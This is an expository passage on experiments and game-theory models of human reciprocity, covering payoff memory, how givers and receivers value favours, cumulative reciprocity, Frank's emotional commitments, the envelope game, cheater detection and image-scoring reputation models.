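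People also need some memory to learn which way of treating others benefits them most. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) simulated players of the donation game who copied the strategies of more successful players. Such models usually let players compare their average payoffs from all their games. When players compared only their payoffs from the latest round, cooperation fell from 52% to 37% if the benefit of helping was three times the cost, and from 98% to 51% if it was ten times the cost.

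A defector can look successful in a single round. If the defector's partner forgives, the defector gets b, while two cooperators get b − c each. An observer who knows nothing about earlier rounds will then tend to copy the defector. To prevent this, cooperators must forgive fewer than half of all defections, however valuable the help is. Remembering two or three payoffs was enough to bring cooperation close to the level reached with perfect payoff memory. However, the simulated players never forgot a partner's last move, so this result does not solve the problem that Stevens and colleagues found.

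### How givers and receivers value the same favour

Ana and Ben may remember the same favour and still disagree about what it was worth. Earlier research suggested two opposite predictions. One was that givers would value a favour more than receivers do, because people tend to overrate their own contributions. The other was that receivers would value it more, because good manners require them to make much of a favour and givers to play it down.

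Francis Flynn, a researcher in organisational behaviour, suggested in *What have you done for me lately?* (2003) that the value people place on a favour changes with time. He surveyed customer service staff at an American airline, who often covered each other's shifts. Some described a favour they had done for a colleague and others a favour they had received. Receivers valued recent favours more than givers did, but receivers valued older favours less than recent ones, while givers valued older favours more. The survey compared different favours of different ages, so part of this pattern could come from which favours people still remembered.

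Givers and receivers also pay attention to different things. In six experiments published in 2009, the behavioural scientists Yan Zhang and Nicholas Epley found that givers thought more about what a favour had cost them, while receivers thought more about how much it had helped. Givers therefore expected repayment in proportion to their costs, but receivers repaid mainly in proportion to their benefits. This can leave two fair-minded people each convinced that the other is in debt:

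| Favour | Hours it costs the giver | Hours it saves the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Ana drives Ben to the airport | 3 | 2 |
| Ben repairs Ana's bicycle | 3 | 2 |

Ana and Ben each spend three hours helping the other and gain two hours from the other's help. They have done exactly as much for each other, but each correctly counts the hours given and gained and so thinks the other owes them an hour.

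If each favour had instead cost two hours and saved three, each person would feel an hour in debt to the other. This is normally the case in the donation game, where the benefit b is greater than the cost c. The dispute arises only when a favour costs more than it brings, or comes to seem that way. Flynn's survey suggests that this can happen over time, because receivers come to see the benefit as smaller and givers come to see the effort as greater.

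Small differences in how people value favours can also add up. Suppose Ana and Ben always return a favour they consider equal to the last one they received, but the receiver values each favour at 80% of what the giver does. If the first favour is worth 10 to its giver, the next will be worth 8, the one after that 6.4, and the tenth return only about 1. Each may come to see the other as one of Trivers's subtle cheaters, although neither has tried to give less than they got. If receivers valued favours more than givers do, the favours would grow instead.

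Zhang and Epley argue in *Exaggerated, Mispredicted, and Misplaced* that receivers appreciate the thought behind a gift only when something prompts them to consider it, such as a bad gift from a friend. Givers have no such prompt, so they misjudge when receivers will appreciate their thoughtfulness.

A refusal is even harder to value, because Ana may not know how hard it would have been for Ben to help that day. Degan, Li and Xie (2024) designed a repeated game around this problem in *Favor Exchange with Private Costs*. In the game, a favour always gives the recipient the same benefit, but it costs the provider either a little or a lot, and only the provider knows which.

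Suppose a favour gains the recipient 3 units, and the helper is equally likely to lose 1 or 4. The pair does best if each helps only when the loss is 1, so a good partner refuses half the time. If Ana thinks Ben is equally likely to be a good partner or someone who never helps, one refusal lowers the chance that he is a good partner to one in three. Three refusals in a row lower it to one in nine. She needs several occasions to tell the difference, and Ben can take advantage of this by exaggerating how busy he is.

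### A running tally with some tolerance

Instead of judging every refusal, Ana and Ben could watch how far the whole exchange has drifted out of balance. In 2022 Li and co-authors, among them Rossetti and Hilbe, proposed a strategy called cumulative reciprocity. A player who uses it subtracts their own defections from the partner's, and cooperates as long as the difference does not exceed a fixed tolerance. In the example below, Ben uses this strategy with a tolerance of 1, and Ana means to cooperate but makes two mistakes:

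| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's tally before the round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ana's move | cooperate | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Ben's move | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | defect | cooperate |

Ben lets the first mistake pass, retaliates once after the second and then cooperates again. He has to remember only one number, which reflects the entire history. Someone who always defected would get only two favours from him, whereas generous tit for tat would keep forgiving a share of the defections. With Axelrod's payoffs, a partner can finish at most 10 points ahead of Ben, however long they play. A calculating partner would still take advantage of his tolerance by defecting once, because Ben wouldn't retaliate.

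Cumulative reciprocity also describes people's behaviour fairly well. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Evolution of Cooperation through cumulative reciprocity* (2022) reports an online experiment in which pairs of people played for small sums. The strategy predicted their choices more accurately than other rules did, especially when the experimenters introduced errors. Similarly, Fudenberg and colleagues found that most people looked back more than one round in games with errors.

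A running tally works badly if the two players' tallies disagree. Suppose Ana and Ben each believe that the other is two favours behind, which is more than either will tolerate, so both refuse to help. Because each counts one refusal against the other and one against themselves, both still believe the other is two favours behind. They will go on refusing until one of them helps by mistake or decides to forgive the debt. Every favour in the experiment had the same fixed value, which gave players little to disagree about, so it could not show how often this happens to people who value favours differently.

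### Not counting between friends

Two people can also avoid disputes over who owes whom by not keeping count. In 1979, the psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills distinguished exchange relationships from communal ones. People in an exchange relationship give a benefit because they have received one or expect one in return, while people in a communal relationship give because the other person needs it.

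In one of their experiments, unmarried male students helped a woman working on a similar task. Some had reason to think she was single and wanted to meet people, and others knew she was married. She then either just thanked the student or repaid him as well. Students who expected only an exchange liked her more when she repaid them, but those who might have hoped for a closer relationship liked her less.

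Clark measured record-keeping more directly in a 1984 paper. Two people took turns marking number sequences in a grid and expected to share a reward for the ones they found. The second person could use a pen of the same colour as the first person's or a different one. Only different colours would show afterwards who had found what. Strangers usually chose a different colour, and friends did so less often.

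Returning a favour promptly settles the debt, which suits strangers who may never meet again. To a friend, it may suggest that the other person saw the help as a trade or doesn't want to owe them anything. Leaving a favour unreturned for a while shows that both expect the friendship to last. This would explain the students' reactions, but the experiment measured only how much they liked the woman, not how they interpreted her returning the favour.

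Friends who don't keep count of favours never have to agree on what a lift to the airport is worth, but someone who regularly gives a little less can easily exploit them. Many people probably do something in between. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology cites psychological research in which most people in close relationships had only a general sense of whether the relationship was fair. Friends may therefore still be reciprocating but tolerating much larger imbalances. This is hard to rule out in a single experimental session, because a friend who never helps may take months to exceed what the other will tolerate.

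### Where people expect one-way giving

In some relationships, people don't seem to take turns at all. The anthropologist David Graeber argued that people expect repayment only between equals. In a hierarchy, he argued, a generous act sets a precedent, and people expect the same person to give again. Chen and Saxe (2026), in *Expectations of Reciprocal Generosity Are Specific to Equal Relationships*, tested this idea in six experiments with 599 American adults.

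In the first experiment, participants read 18 short stories in which one person did something generous for another, such as buying coffee or cooking a meal. They then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly the two characters would expect the same person, or the other person, to do it next time:

| How the story described the relationship | Same person gives again | Other person gives next |
|---|---|---|
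| No description | 4.75 | 4.61 |
| Equal power, status or influence | 4.49 | 4.75 |
| Unequal power, status or influence | 5.25 | 3.48 |

Without a description of the pair, participants had no clear preference. Describing the pair as equals produced only a slight expectation that they would take turns, while describing them as unequal produced a strong expectation of one-way giving. That expectation was weaker in later experiments, where the gap of almost 1.8 points shrank to 0.8 when the stories made clear who ranked higher and to 0.4 when they used familiar labels such as boss and employee. Whether the generous person ranked higher or lower made no difference.

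Part of the effect comes from customs about particular tasks. An American employee normally walks to the boss's office for a meeting, so people may expect the employee to do so next time, whoever walked last time. To separate custom from precedent, Chen and Saxe first asked participants who would be generous, then told them who had been, and then asked who would be generous next time. When the generous person in a hierarchy was the one they had predicted, participants expected that person to give again roughly 70–76% of the time. When it was the other person, they expected a repeat 40–45% of the time, about twice the 20% for equals. Both custom and precedent therefore matter, and a single surprising act of generosity often wasn't enough to create a new expectation.

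In the last two experiments, participants made their own choices. They imagined visiting a remote society and met each simulated partner twice. Each time, both chose whether to give or receive. In the final experiment, if one chose to give and the other to receive, the receiver got 2 points and the giver got 1. If both chose the same role, neither got anything. Taking turns over two meetings would earn each of them 3 points, while repeating the same roles would earn one 4 and the other 2.

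After a successful first meeting with a partner of higher or lower rank, participants kept the same role about 76–84% of the time, even though this meant that some of them gave twice. With an equal partner, they kept the same role slightly more than half the time, so even equals did not reliably take turns, perhaps because anyone who switches roles earns nothing if the partner does not switch too.

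Saxe suggested to MIT News that keeping track of turns is extra work that people do when they want a relationship to be equal. In many close or hierarchical relationships, they follow precedent because it is easier. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *How taking turns communicates desired equality in social relationships*, found that people also treat turn-taking as a sign of an equal relationship, and expect those who want equality to show it by returning favours. If so, an employee who insists on buying the boss's next coffee may seem to be claiming to be the boss's equal.

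These results limit how far games between strangers apply to everyday life, but they do not show that hierarchies lack reciprocity. Chen and Saxe asked about the next occasion of the same kind, not the balance over a longer period. An employer who always pays for the coffee may receive loyalty or unpaid overtime in return, but Chen and Saxe would still have counted this as one-way giving. The participants were all American adults, and people in other societies may differ in whom they treat as equals.

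### Money as a record of help

Strangers have no shared history, and many will never meet again. Suppose Ana can help Ben, Ben can help Cleo, and Cleo can help Ana. None of them can repay the person who helped them, so direct reciprocity fails. A single token can solve the problem if Ben starts with it. He gives it to Ana when she helps him, Ana gives it to Cleo, and Cleo gives it back to Ben. Everyone has then helped once and received help once, without having to remember who helped whom.

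The economist Narayana Kocherlakota made this idea precise in *Money Is Memory* (1998). He proved that people could achieve anything without money that they can achieve with it, if they knew the complete history of everyone they had dealt with, directly or through others. Money is therefore a partial substitute for a public record of that history. It holds much less information, because Ana's token does not show whom she helped or whether she earned it.

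The economists Gabriele Camera, Marco Casari and Maria Bigoni tested whether people would use tokens in this way. In their 2013 experiment, participants in groups of 2 to 32 could repeatedly help an anonymous partner, who changed over time in the larger groups. Cooperation declined as groups grew, even though the gains from helping stayed the same. In other sessions, participants also had tokens that the experimenters would not exchange for anything. They began to reward help with tokens and demand a token before helping, and cooperation no longer declined with group size.

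Every group could have cooperated fully without tokens if everyone had helped until they saw a defection and then stopped. But this required trusting strangers to follow the same rule, and few people in large groups did. With tokens, people also agree on the price before the favour, so they have less to argue about later. But someone who helps only in return for a token will turn away a person who has none. Asking a friend for payment would also turn a communal relationship into an exchange.

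### Debts that run for years

The memory and game experiments lasted a single session, while favours between friends or colleagues may be years apart. If the forgetting curve that Stevens and colleagues found held after a thousand intervening encounters, the error rate would be about 47%, almost as bad as guessing. Nobody has tested this. The curve probably wouldn't hold, because their participants had to remember equally important moves, whereas people are much less likely to forget who lent them a month's rent than who held a door. On the other hand, the researchers cite an estimate from English Christmas card lists that a person's social network contains about 125 people, many more than the fifteen partners in their largest group.

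Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, modelled partners who take turns helping and whose behaviour changes how much later favours are worth. Partners generally cooperated less when they took turns than when they acted at the same time, partly because a defector could leave the other player with more of the damage. But the players remember each turn perfectly, so the model doesn't cover favours that fade from memory over several years.

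Flynn's survey comes closest to measuring that process, but it gathered only one person's account of each favour. To find out how often two people disagree about a debt, a researcher would need both accounts soon after the favour and again years later. By then the relationship may have changed. If Ana has become Ben's manager, it is unclear whether either still expects him to repay a favour she did him when they were equals. After ten years, Ana may also have forgotten what favour Ben did for her and remember only whether he seemed glad to do it.

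## Experiments on judging why someone helps

Suppose Ben drives Ana to the airport every month, and Ana does his accounts. He may drive her because he cares what happens to her, or because he wants the accounts done. His driving looks the same either way while both favours continue. The difference appears when petrol becomes expensive, or when Ana falls ill and can do nothing for him for a year. If Ben helps only while he benefits, he will stop then, so Ana has reason to care about his motive as well as his driving.

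### The banker's paradox

Tooby and Cosmides (1996), in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, compare Ana's problem to borrowing money. Banks prefer to lend to people who can repay, so those who most need a loan are the least likely to get one. Similarly, a hunter-gatherer who falls seriously ill needs more help than before and can offer less in return. If her companions help only to get help in return, they will desert her when she could die without them.

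Only some kinds of trouble have this effect. Someone drowning within reach of a branch can soon return favours once rescued, so even a calculating companion should hold out the branch. Nursing a dangerously ill person for months takes far more time and effort, and the patient may die anyway.

One protection is to be hard to replace. Suppose Cleo's help is worth 5 to Ana, but a neighbour could provide help worth 4.5. Ben's help is worth only 2, but nobody else can provide it. Ana would lose 0.5 without Cleo and 2 without Ben, so she has more reason to rescue Ben. Tooby and Cosmides predicted that people would therefore develop unusual skills, seek out groups that lack what they offer, and feel jealous of newcomers who offer the same thing. They knew of no experiments on these traits, and people might do these things for other reasons, such as wanting status.

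A fair-weather friend is hard to recognise in good times because he behaves like a true one. The best evidence is what people do in a crisis, especially how much they will sacrifice for each unit of benefit they provide. Tooby and Cosmides suggest this is why people vividly remember who helped them in serious trouble. They also suggest that people in safe societies rarely see their friends tested, so they may have many warm relationships but still doubt that anyone would help them in a crisis.

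### Emotions as commitments

In his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can make a person worth trusting. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, two players might earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 5 and the other player earns 0. But if cheating a cooperative partner also brings guilt that feels as bad as losing 3 points, it is worth only 2 to the cheat, less than the 3 from cooperating. A person who feels this guilt will cooperate with a trusted partner even if they will never meet again. If such people can recognise one another, they can pair up and earn 3 points each, leaving people without guilt to earn 1 each from one another. This works only if guilt is largely involuntary, since someone who could switch it off whenever cheating would earn more would be no safer as a partner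 than someone who felt none.

Frank expected some cheats to survive. Suppose checking a stranger's sincerity lowers a cooperator's payoff by 0.5 points and is always accurate. A cooperator who checks can find another cooperator and earn 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 points. One who doesn't check earns 3h on average, where h is the share of cooperators in the population. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if h is below 5/6. Above that level, cooperators stop checking, and cheats spread by exploiting them. Below it, cooperators check and avoid the cheats, who then do badly, so the population ends up as a mixture of the two.

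According to *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Frank expected scrutiny to increase with the damage cheats do. By the same reasoning, skill at deception should increase with the gains from cheating, so neither the cheats nor those scrutinizing them will necessarily win permanently.

### The envelope game

Ana can learn something about Ben's commitment from whether he asks what he would give up by doing a favour. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) models this idea as a repeated game. In each round, Ben receives a sealed envelope with the amount he would gain by defecting written inside. He can open it or leave it closed, and then he either helps Ana or defects. Ana sees both choices and decides whether to end the relationship. If she continues, they meet again with probability δ.

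Ben earns a whenever he helps. If he defects, he earns a small temptation t₁ with probability p and a large one t₂ with probability 1 − p, and both exceed a. Helping without looking is an equilibrium, with Ana leaving if Ben looks, when

a/(1 − δ) ≥ pt₁ + (1 − p)t₂.

The left side is what Ben expects from a lasting relationship, and the right side is the average temptation. If Ben looks, Ana will leave no matter what he does next, so he might as well defect. Before he opens the envelope, he can expect only the average temptation.

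If Ana doesn't mind Ben looking and leaves only when he defects, he will sometimes know that the temptation is large. He always helps only if the relationship is worth more than the largest temptation:

a/(1 − δ) ≥ t₂.

For example, let a be 1, δ be 0.8, and the temptation be 2 in four rounds out of five and 10 in the fifth. The relationship is worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 to Ben. The average temptation is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6, so helping without looking is an equilibrium. Helping after looking is not, because 5 is less than 10. Ben's expected totals are as follows:

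| Ben's strategy | Ana leaves if he looks | Ana leaves only if he defects |
|---|---|---|
| Help without looking | 5 | 5 |
| Look, but always help | 1 | 5 |
| Look, and help only if the temptation is small | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| Always defect | 3.6 | 3.6 |

If Ana judges Ben only by whether he helps, his best plan is to help until a large temptation appears. If she gains 1 when he helps and loses 6 when he defects, this plan gives her an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.4 a round, so she would be better off without him. With these temptations, helping without looking is an equilibrium once δ reaches about 0.72, while helping after looking requires a δ of at least 0.9.

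Hoffman and colleagues proved that if there is even a small chance of Ben looking, Ana does better to pay attention to whether he does. This helps explain why she would leave someone who looked and then helped, even though he has done her no harm. They also simulated populations that started with random mixtures of strategies. Some ended up with no cooperation and others with helpers who didn't look. Where the relationship was worth more than even the largest temptation, some populations kept a mixture of helpers who looked and helpers who didn't.

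The model would explain why a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how many pages it has. It could also explain why friends dislike keeping count, since a friend who counts favours is probably looking at how much effort each one takes. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) shows that people who ignore the payoffs can be more attractive partners even for a single interaction.

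### Whether people trust helpers who don't check

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments on whether people help without weighing the cost in order to appear trustworthy. In one, participants could find out the exact cost of helping before they decided. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. People were more likely to help without checking or dwelling on the cost when others could see how they decided. Observers trusted these helpers more, and the helpers did prove more trustworthy.

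Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated the cost-checking test with about 2,600 people in Britain. Each potential helper had 10p and learned that a cheat had left someone with nothing. Helping would give the victim 15p and cost the helper between nothing and 10p. The helper could check the exact cost, which was always 5p, before deciding. An observer then chose how much of another 10p to entrust to the helper. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the helper decided what share to return.

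When nobody could see whether they checked, 78% of participants did so. When observers could see, 69% did. Among those who helped, the results were:

| | Did not check the cost | Checked the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 10p that observers entrusted | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| Share of the tripled money that helpers returned | 48.7% | 43.5% |

An observer who entrusted the full 10p would get back about 14.6p on average from a helper who hadn't checked and 13.1p from one who had. So not checking was a sign of trustworthiness, but both kinds of helper were worth trusting. The difference in what observers entrusted was small enough to be due to chance. The difference was larger, at 68.3% against 62.7%, among observers who understood the instructions very well.

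In a similar experiment, participants could pay to punish the cheat instead of helping the victim. They again checked the cost less often when watched, but observers did not trust those who punished without checking any more than those who checked first. Someone who punishes without checking the cost may be principled or may simply enjoy hurting people.

A replication attempt in 2024 failed, according to FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in the online atlas of replications. The attempt was part of Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues' *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), which tested one result from each of 26 papers and reproduced 14. Because it tested only one result from Jordan and colleagues' paper, it does not settle the others. Engeler and Raihani's larger experiment supports two of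 them: people check less when watched, and those who don't check return more. The evidence that observers reward people for not checking is weaker.

### Speed, smiles and personal gain

Outside the laboratory, people rarely see anyone open an envelope, so they must rely on other clues, such as hesitation. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants read about people who had found a lost wallet. The participants thought better of those who returned it without hesitating than of those who hesitated first.

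Hurrying people may not make them kinder. In 2012 David Rand and two co-authors reported that people under time pressure contributed more to a group. The *Registered Replication Report* on that experiment found no sign that time pressure caused cooperation. A difference remained only among participants who had kept to the time limits, and they may have been unusual to begin with. Speed could still be a useful clue if people who are already inclined to help tend to decide faster.

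People also respond to facial expressions. Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2017), in *Separating conditional and unconditional cooperation in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma game*, varied whether partners were shown smiling or angry. Participants were more willing to cooperate with smiling partners, in addition to any response to how those partners had behaved. The experimenters had chosen the expressions, so a smile in this game did not prove that a partner was kind.

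People give less credit for a good deed when the person doing it gains from it. In 2014, George Newman and Daylian Cain asked participants to judge a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. They thought him less moral if she worked at a homeless shelter than if she worked at a coffee shop, although only the shelter work helped people in need.

Discounting self-interested help may be unfair to the volunteer, but it makes sense for someone deciding whom to trust. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014) had people divide money with someone who had no say. Some knew that their choice might affect whether another person trusted them later, and others did not. A generous choice was more convincing as a sign of trustworthiness when it came from someone who had not known this and when the experimenters reliably revealed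 the choice.

### Predicting who will defect

Frank's theory requires people to recognise a cooperative partner at least some of the time. In 1993 he tested this with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. Small groups talked for up to half an hour, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma. Each participant predicted the others' choices, and the predictions were more accurate than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) replicated the result in three further studies. They consider this method a better test than most research on first impressions, because a player who plans to defect has a good reason to hide that plan.

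Accuracy figures have to be compared with a baseline. If three-quarters of players cooperate, someone who predicts that everyone will cooperate is right 75% of the time without judging individual players. Even judging better than chance may bring only a small benefit. Suppose half of all strangers would defect and Ana classifies each type correctly 60% of the time. Choosing someone she judges cooperative raises her chance of a cooperative partner from 50% to 60%. With Axelrod's payoffs, this raises her expected score by 0.3 points if she cooperates.

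Knowing about the game in advance may also affect how well people can identify defectors. When students made small talk without knowing a prisoner's dilemma would follow, they could not tell afterwards who had defected. Of the people who watched the conversations on video, only those who had not heard about the game came close to beating chance. Crossed arms, leaning back, and touching the hands or face, which researchers had proposed as warning signs, did not predict defection. People who know a game is coming can discuss it and make promises, which players in the chat experiments usually kept. Some of the accuracy in games that players know about beforehand may therefore come from what people say rather than from involuntary signs of emotion.

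In 2007 Jan Verplaetse and two co-authors found that people could identify defectors somewhat better than chance from photographs taken at the moment of decision, but not from neutral portraits. This suggests that viewers were responding to a passing expression rather than a dishonest-looking face.

### Looking for cheats with four cards

In *Cognitive Adaptations for Social Exchange*, Cosmides and Tooby (1992) argue that people evolved specialised ways of reasoning about exchange. Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. A participant sees one side of each of four cards and decides which to turn over to check a rule of the form "if P, then Q". Only the cards showing P and not-Q can reveal a violation. When the rule is about arbitrary letters and numbers, usually fewer than a quarter of people choose exactly those two.

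Leda Cosmides wrote versions about an imaginary people who allow only tattooed, married men to eat cassava root, a prized food. Each card describes one man, with his food on one side and his tattoo, or lack of one, on the other. She also tried the rule in reverse:

| Card | Needed for "If he eats cassava, he must have a tattoo" | Needed for "If he has a tattoo, he eats cassava" | Could reveal a cheat |
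|---|---|---|---|
| Eats cassava | yes | no | yes |
| Eats another food | no | yes | no |
| Has a tattoo | no | yes | no |
| Has no tattoo | yes | no | yes |

About three-quarters of participants chose the correct cards when the story presented the first rule as a condition for receiving a benefit, but only about a fifth did when it presented the rule as a description of local habits. With the reversed rule, most people still chose the cards that could reveal a cheat, although this was logically wrong. Their success with the first rule was therefore not simply due to a better grasp of logic.

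Tooby and Cosmides report that people are good at finding violations that benefit someone, but not innocent mistakes that benefit nobody. People are also not especially good at finding altruists, who do what is required but refuse the benefit. What counts as cheating also depends on whose side a person takes. If a firm promises a pension after ten years' work, an employer looks for people who collect it too early, while an employee looks for people who worked ten years and got nothing. People in the Ecuadorian Amazon who live by hunting and gardening were also good at finding cheaters.

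Critics accept that the story changes the answers but dispute the reason. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn general rules about permission and obligation. People also do well with safety rules, such as wearing gloves to clean up blood, where there is no exchange and nobody to cheat. This supports a broader explanation than cheater detection, but Cosmides and Tooby attribute it to a separate system for dealing with hazards. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that participants take a social rule as given and look for people who break it, but have to test whether a descriptive rule is true. Participants also scored well with descriptive rules when Dan Sperber and two co-authors wrote stories that made the right cards seem relevant.

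These objections make it very doubtful that the card task can show a specialised, evolved ability. The Amazon result shows that the skill is widespread, but people everywhere could learn it from dealing with one another. The task is also easier than Ana's problem in that the cards state who took what and who was entitled to it, whereas Ana has to find out whether Ben was really busy when he refused to help.

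### What makes sincerity hard to fake

Trivers pointed out that cheats can profit by faking signs of sincerity. When Gambetta and Przepiorka let participants describe their own earlier choices, those who had been mean lied about it and were later untrustworthy. In a trust game by the economist Nick Feltovich, investors cooperated substantially more when they could see what a partner had done before, but a message from the partner had little effect. The chats in repeated games raised cooperation much more, perhaps because both sides could talk and a broken promise could end a profitable relationship.

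Help that requires a sacrifice can be an honest signal if giving it is worthwhile only for helpers who will later honor trust. *Cooperating to show that you care* describes a model in which one player can help another, who then decides whether to trust the helper. Suppose Ben loses 5 by helping Ana, and she gains 5. If she then trusts him and he honors her trust, both get 3. If he betrays her, he gets 5 and she gets 0. If she doesn't trust him, each gets 1.

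If Ben cares only about his own payoff, being trusted raises it by 4 points, from 1 to 5, so he won't give up 5 points to earn Ana's trust. If instead his prospects depend on hers, so that each point she gains is worth 0.8 to him, giving up 5 points to help her gain 5 leaves him only 5 − 0.8 × 5 = 1 point worse off. Repaying her trust is then worth 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4 to him, more than the 5 from betraying her and the 1.8 from not being trusted. He helps and then repays her, so Ana can safely treat the help as a sign that he has a stake in her welfare. If helping her took only 2 points, a selfish Ben could gain by helping her and then betraying her.

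A sacrifice can signal that someone is more likely to return trust even if it benefits nobody, as with some displays of loyalty. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, this works because patient people are more willing both to make a sacrifice now and to return trust later.

Signals that take little effort are harder to explain. According to *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, game-show contestants who initiated laughter were more likely to cooperate, though a defector can laugh just as easily. Laughter may be reliable when both people want the same outcome, because then neither has a reason to mislead the other. Lying on the show carried some risk, since contestants who exaggerated the value of their hidden prizes met with less cooperation. Only 82 of 429 contestants in the penultimate round lied in this way.

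### Generosity when partners can choose

Tooby and Cosmides point out that people have time for only a few close friends. Returning favours reliably may not be enough to win one of those places, because someone else may offer more. In 2007 Pat Barclay and Robb Willer tested whether this makes people compete to be generous. Participants played a game in which giving money increased the total, and another person learned how much each had given. They gave more when that person could choose one of them as a future partner than when the experimenters assigned partners at random. The choosers tended to pick the more generous players.

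Competition can thus make a calculating person generous, so generosity is weaker evidence of motive. Ana may still benefit from choosing the more generous candidate as long as she can leave for someone better. But leaving becomes harder when she falls ill and fewer people want her as a partner, so partner choice does not solve the banker's paradox.

### Whether kindness to strangers is disguised calculation

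People often help strangers they expect never to meet again. In 2011 Andrew Delton and three co-authors, including Cosmides and Tooby, argued that such generosity could have evolved through direct reciprocity because nobody can be sure that a meeting is the last. *Predictable and predictive emotions* restates the argument that a readiness to trust could benefit people overall because they have long lived with the possibility of dealing with someone again.

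Mistaking a repeated relationship for a one-off meeting loses a player much more than the opposite mistake. Suppose helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other player 3. Ana's partner uses tit for tat, and δ is 0.9 if the relationship is repeated. In a one-off meeting, helping loses Ana 1 point. In a repeated relationship, always helping earns her 20 points, while always defecting earns her only 3. She should therefore help if the chance of a repeated relationship is above 1/18, or about 6%. Accordingly, Delton and colleagues' simulated players evolved to cooperate even when the evidence suggested a single meeting.

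Matthew Zefferman replied in 2014 that this result depended on giving the players too few strategies. Besides helping from the start or never helping, Ana could defect in the first round and cooperate afterwards. In a repeated relationship with the same tit-for-tat player, she would earn 3 in round one, lose 1 in round two when the other player retaliates, and earn 2 in each later round. Her expected total is 18.3, only 1.7 less than if she helped throughout. With this option available, helping a stranger at the first meeting is worthwhile only if the chance of a continuing relationship is above 1/2.7, or about 37%. Uncertainty still favours some generosity, but much less of it. Zefferman thought it more likely that people help strangers because they learn and follow the norms of their society.

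Hoffman and colleagues offer another explanation, in which people are trusted more if they help without considering whether anyone can repay them. In support, they cite an experiment in which participants cooperated more with people who had helped a third party while believing that nobody could reciprocate.

Under all of these theories, people can be generous without secretly calculating what they will gain. Natural selection could have favoured sincere concern for others because it brought benefits on average, just as it favoured hunger without requiring people to think about nutrition. The theories don't settle whether a particular person gives out of concern, but experiments can test this by offering people a way to avoid giving.

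Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier studied why people give to door-to-door fundraisers in a 2012 paper. Some households received a flyer that announced when the fundraiser would visit. This reduced the share who opened the door by 9–25%. When the flyer also had a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28–42%. Many of the missing donors would evidently have given to avoid the discomfort of refusing someone face to face. Others still opened the door and gave, so social pressure was not the only motive.

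Malmendier and two co-authors argued in 2014 that similar pressure explains some of the reciprocity in laboratory games. A participant who has just received money from a stranger usually has to decide how much to return, and cannot avoid the decision the way someone at home can avoid a caller by not answering the door.

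## Reputation experiments among people who do not meet again

People who play tit for tat punish a freeloader by refusing to help at the next meeting, which has no effect on a freeloader who never meets the same person twice. Suppose Dan accepts a favour from Ana, gives nothing in return and never sees her again, then does the same to Ben and Cleo. All three help him because tit for tat players help every new partner. If each favour takes 1 point from the helper and gives Dan 3, he gains 9 points and they lose 1 each. If Ben knew how Dan had treated Ana, he could refuse him at their first meeting.

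### A score for past conduct

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled players who keep such records. Each encounter randomly pairs a possible donor with a recipient. Everyone starts with a score of 0, which rises by one when they help and falls by one when they refuse. A player using image scoring helps only recipients whose score is high enough. In one simulation, 100 players with various thresholds had an average of 2.5 encounters per generation. After 166 generations, everyone helped exactly those whose score was at least 0. Recipients almost never helped their donors in return, so direct reciprocity cannot explain this result, but donors also gave up only a tenth of what recipients gained.

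A simpler version shows how much players need to know. A player's score is now good or bad, depending only on their last decision as a donor. Discriminators help everyone except those they know to be bad, and q is the chance that they know a given recipient's score. Imagine a single defector among discriminators, and compare what each earns from one turn as donor and one as recipient. A discriminator gives up c and receives b. The defector gives up nothing and receives b only from donors who do not know the score, which is worth (1 − q)b on average. Discriminators do better when

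b − c > (1 − q)b,

which means q > c/b. If helping costs 1 and brings 3, people must know the record of more than one partner in three. The condition has the same form as the one for direct reciprocity, with knowledge of the partner's record in place of the chance of meeting again.

The defector also gets full help until first refusing someone. The later loss of help outweighs this advantage only if the average number of rounds exceeds (bq + c)/(bq − c), which is 2 if everyone knows every score and 5 if q is 1/2.

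Large groups make players' records harder to follow. When about ten bystanders saw each encounter and the number of encounters per player stayed the same, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

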